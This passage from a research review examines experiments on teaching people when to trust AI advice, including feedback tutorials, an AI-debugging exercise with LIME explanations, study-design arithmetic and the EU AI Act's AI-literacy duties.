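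The experiment also did not measure over-reliance in this report's sense, because it tested whether people resisted persuasion and never required them to accept or reject an answer that was right or wrong. In the hotel task, players rated the chatbot as more ethical than the video group did, although both groups had dealt with the same kind of steering. This raises some doubt about how closely the players were looking.

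### Showing people their own mistakes

People often reject good advice because they think they know better. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial meant to correct this by showing people how well they had done. Its 249 participants answered four-option logic questions, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They did six questions, four practice questions, and then six more. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six. After each practice question, half of the participants saw the right answer and, if they had chosen wrongly, why their choice was wrong. The others did the same practice questions without feedback.

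On the last six questions, the people who had received feedback were no more accurate than the rest and did not rely on the AI more appropriately.

He and colleagues then looked separately at people who had misjudged their own score on the first six questions. The table gives before-and-after results only for those who received the feedback.

| | Overrated themselves (50 people) | Underrated themselves (37 people) |
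|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |
| Final answers correct | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |

The tutorial seems to have helped overconfident participants and harmed those who underestimated themselves. He et al. suggest that the latter learned how good they were and began to feel superior to the AI. Their declines were statistically significant, but the overconfident participants' gains fell short of the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

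Regression to the mean, also a problem in the recruiting-dashboard experiment, would produce much the same results without any tutorial. Luck on the first six questions partly decided who counted as underrating or overrating themselves, and that luck would not carry over to the next six. The average score across both sets was 57 per cent. Scores fell from 73 to 55 per cent among people who had underrated themselves and rose from 46 to 51 per cent among those who had overrated themselves.

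The same objection applies to the finding that feedback made people better judges of their own performance. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. But the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate had been exactly right, so the group had more room to improve than to get worse. If the people who misjudged themselves and then did the practice questions without feedback improved just as much, the tutorial was not the cause.

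### Showing people the AI's mistakes

In an exercise closer to reading explanations, people were asked to debug an AI. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had 234 people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. An AI gave its verdict and coloured the ten words that counted most towards it, using the attribution method LIME. Everyone could also consult guidelines for spotting fake reviews, for example that they tend to name the city where genuine ones name particular places.

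Between two sets of ten reviews, 177 participants did an exercise with eight more reviews. They corrected the colouring of words where they thought it was wrong and said whether the AI's verdict was right. They then saw the true answer and a list of the corrections they had missed. The remaining 57 judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

He and colleagues expected the exercise to teach people when to trust the AI. Afterwards, people who had been wrong on their own switched to the AI's right answer 30 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 39 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent. Accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent. These figures are rough, since each person saw only two wrong verdicts in each set, but they show no sign that people got better at judging when to trust the AI.

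Participants were too sceptical from the start. They estimated that the AI judged about 5.8 reviews in ten correctly, when it actually judged eight correctly. The exercise could only make this worse, because He and colleagues had chosen eight reviews of which the AI got four right. Anyone who took these as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI did no better than chance. Acceptance of correct advice fell most among people who saw the AI's worst examples first, from 43 to 29 per cent.

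The exercise may not have caused the decline. The change in reliance did not differ significantly between people who did the exercise and people who judged the eight reviews in the ordinary way. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so tiredness may have caused some of the decline.

### What might make a lesson work

The table compares the lessons on two features that a teacher might expect to matter.

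| Study | Practice on the kind of task in the test | Feedback during the lesson | Result for right and wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrill and Noetel | No, reading only | No | Fewer mistakes of both kinds |
| Puppart and Aru | No, reading only | No | More right answers rejected, no clear change for wrong ones |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | No, other subjects | Yes, from trying prompts out | Judgements followed the quality of the prompt more closely |
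| Koyuturk and colleagues | No | No | Not separated; final accuracy unchanged |
| Fan and colleagues | No | Yes, on the game | No right or wrong outputs in the test |
| He and colleagues, tutorial | Yes | Yes, with reasons | No difference overall |
| He and colleagues, debugging | Yes | Yes, with corrections | Less right advice accepted, no fewer wrong verdicts |

*Examples from the same task* brought no improvement in the two lessons that used them, though they ought to help because signs of error differ from one task to another. The logic tutorial taught people about logic, in only four questions, and the hotel exercise taught them what fake reviews look like. Neither gave them a sign specific to the AI's mistakes. The intelligence analysts presumably had such a sign, since the flaws in a generated face are visible in the image. Same-task examples may therefore help only where errors look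 alike.

Feedback is the only feature of instruction that researchers have isolated. In both experiments by He and colleagues, the control group worked through the same practice cases without feedback, and on average feedback had no detectable benefit. It might still help with more practice cases, or with cases in which the AI is right as often as it will be in later tasks.

Longer instruction did not consistently work better. A five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, while an exercise within a 51-minute session reduced neither. The two-hour workshop had a better result than most, but its pupils also practised, discussed and worked in groups. No experiment compared shorter and longer versions of the same lesson.

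*A way to check answers* may be the most promising feature, though it is hard to tell how much of its benefit depended on whether the test let people use it. The French pupils learned a routine (compare the answer with the goal, then ask again) and could use it in the test. The Estonian students read similar advice but could not question ChatGPT during their test, and the lesson might have worked better if they could. With logic questions and hotel reviews, a person who doubts the AI's answer has nowhere to check it, whereas a loan officer can telephone an employer to ask whether a job is permanent.

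None of these experiments compared examples from the same task with examples from another, a checking routine with the facts alone, or a general warning with a plain statement of how often the AI is right. They also did not compare learners with and without an AI background, who may need different lessons. No test came more than two days after its lesson, so it is unknown how long any effect lasts.

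Such comparisons would need more people than most of these researchers recruited. In the Estonian experiment, which had 36 students, the standard error for the change in the gap between the two acceptance rates was about 12 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of 10 points, a study needs a standard error of about 3.6 points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, that would take roughly 36 × (12 ÷ 3.6)², or 400 students. Fewer students would be needed if each did more than eight puzzles.

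### Lessons in reading explanations

None of these lessons taught people to read explanations as such. The hotel exercise came closest, because participants worked directly on an attribution, one coloured word at a time. But the researchers based the "correct" colours on guidelines for spotting fake reviews. A participant who learned that the word "Monaco" should be neutral had learned how a sensible judge would treat it. The AI may have counted the word as a sign of a fake, in which case the original colour accurately showed the AI's bad reason. The exercise rewarded people for making the explanation plausible, and gave them little practice in using an odd explanation as a clue that the verdict was wrong.

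In the logic experiment, half of the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the five passages that had most influenced the AI. The highlights made no difference to their decisions, with or without the tutorial, which did not cover how to read them. All the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment had a printed tutorial on attribution charts, so it is impossible to say what that tutorial added.

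A proper test would take people who use attribution charts at work and teach a random half of them the facts that readers most often miss, namely that a bar does not predict what happens when an input changes and that the bars still add up when the output is wrong. That half would then practise on cases with a planted fault, such as a temporary job recorded as permanent, mixed with sound cases in the proportion they meet at work. Afterwards everyone would judge new cases, some with the charts and some without. If the training helped equally with and without the charts, people would have learned to check files, and the improvement could not be credited to the charts.

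European law already rests on the assumption that employers can teach such skills. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with them. This duty has applied since February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training, so employers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the 2024 wording. For high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, the Act as adopted also requires suppliers to enable human overseers to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. The Commission also proposed delaying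 the high-risk rules. The Act sets no test of whether an overseer can interpret an output, and neither an attendance record nor a higher self-rating would show that a loan officer has this skill.
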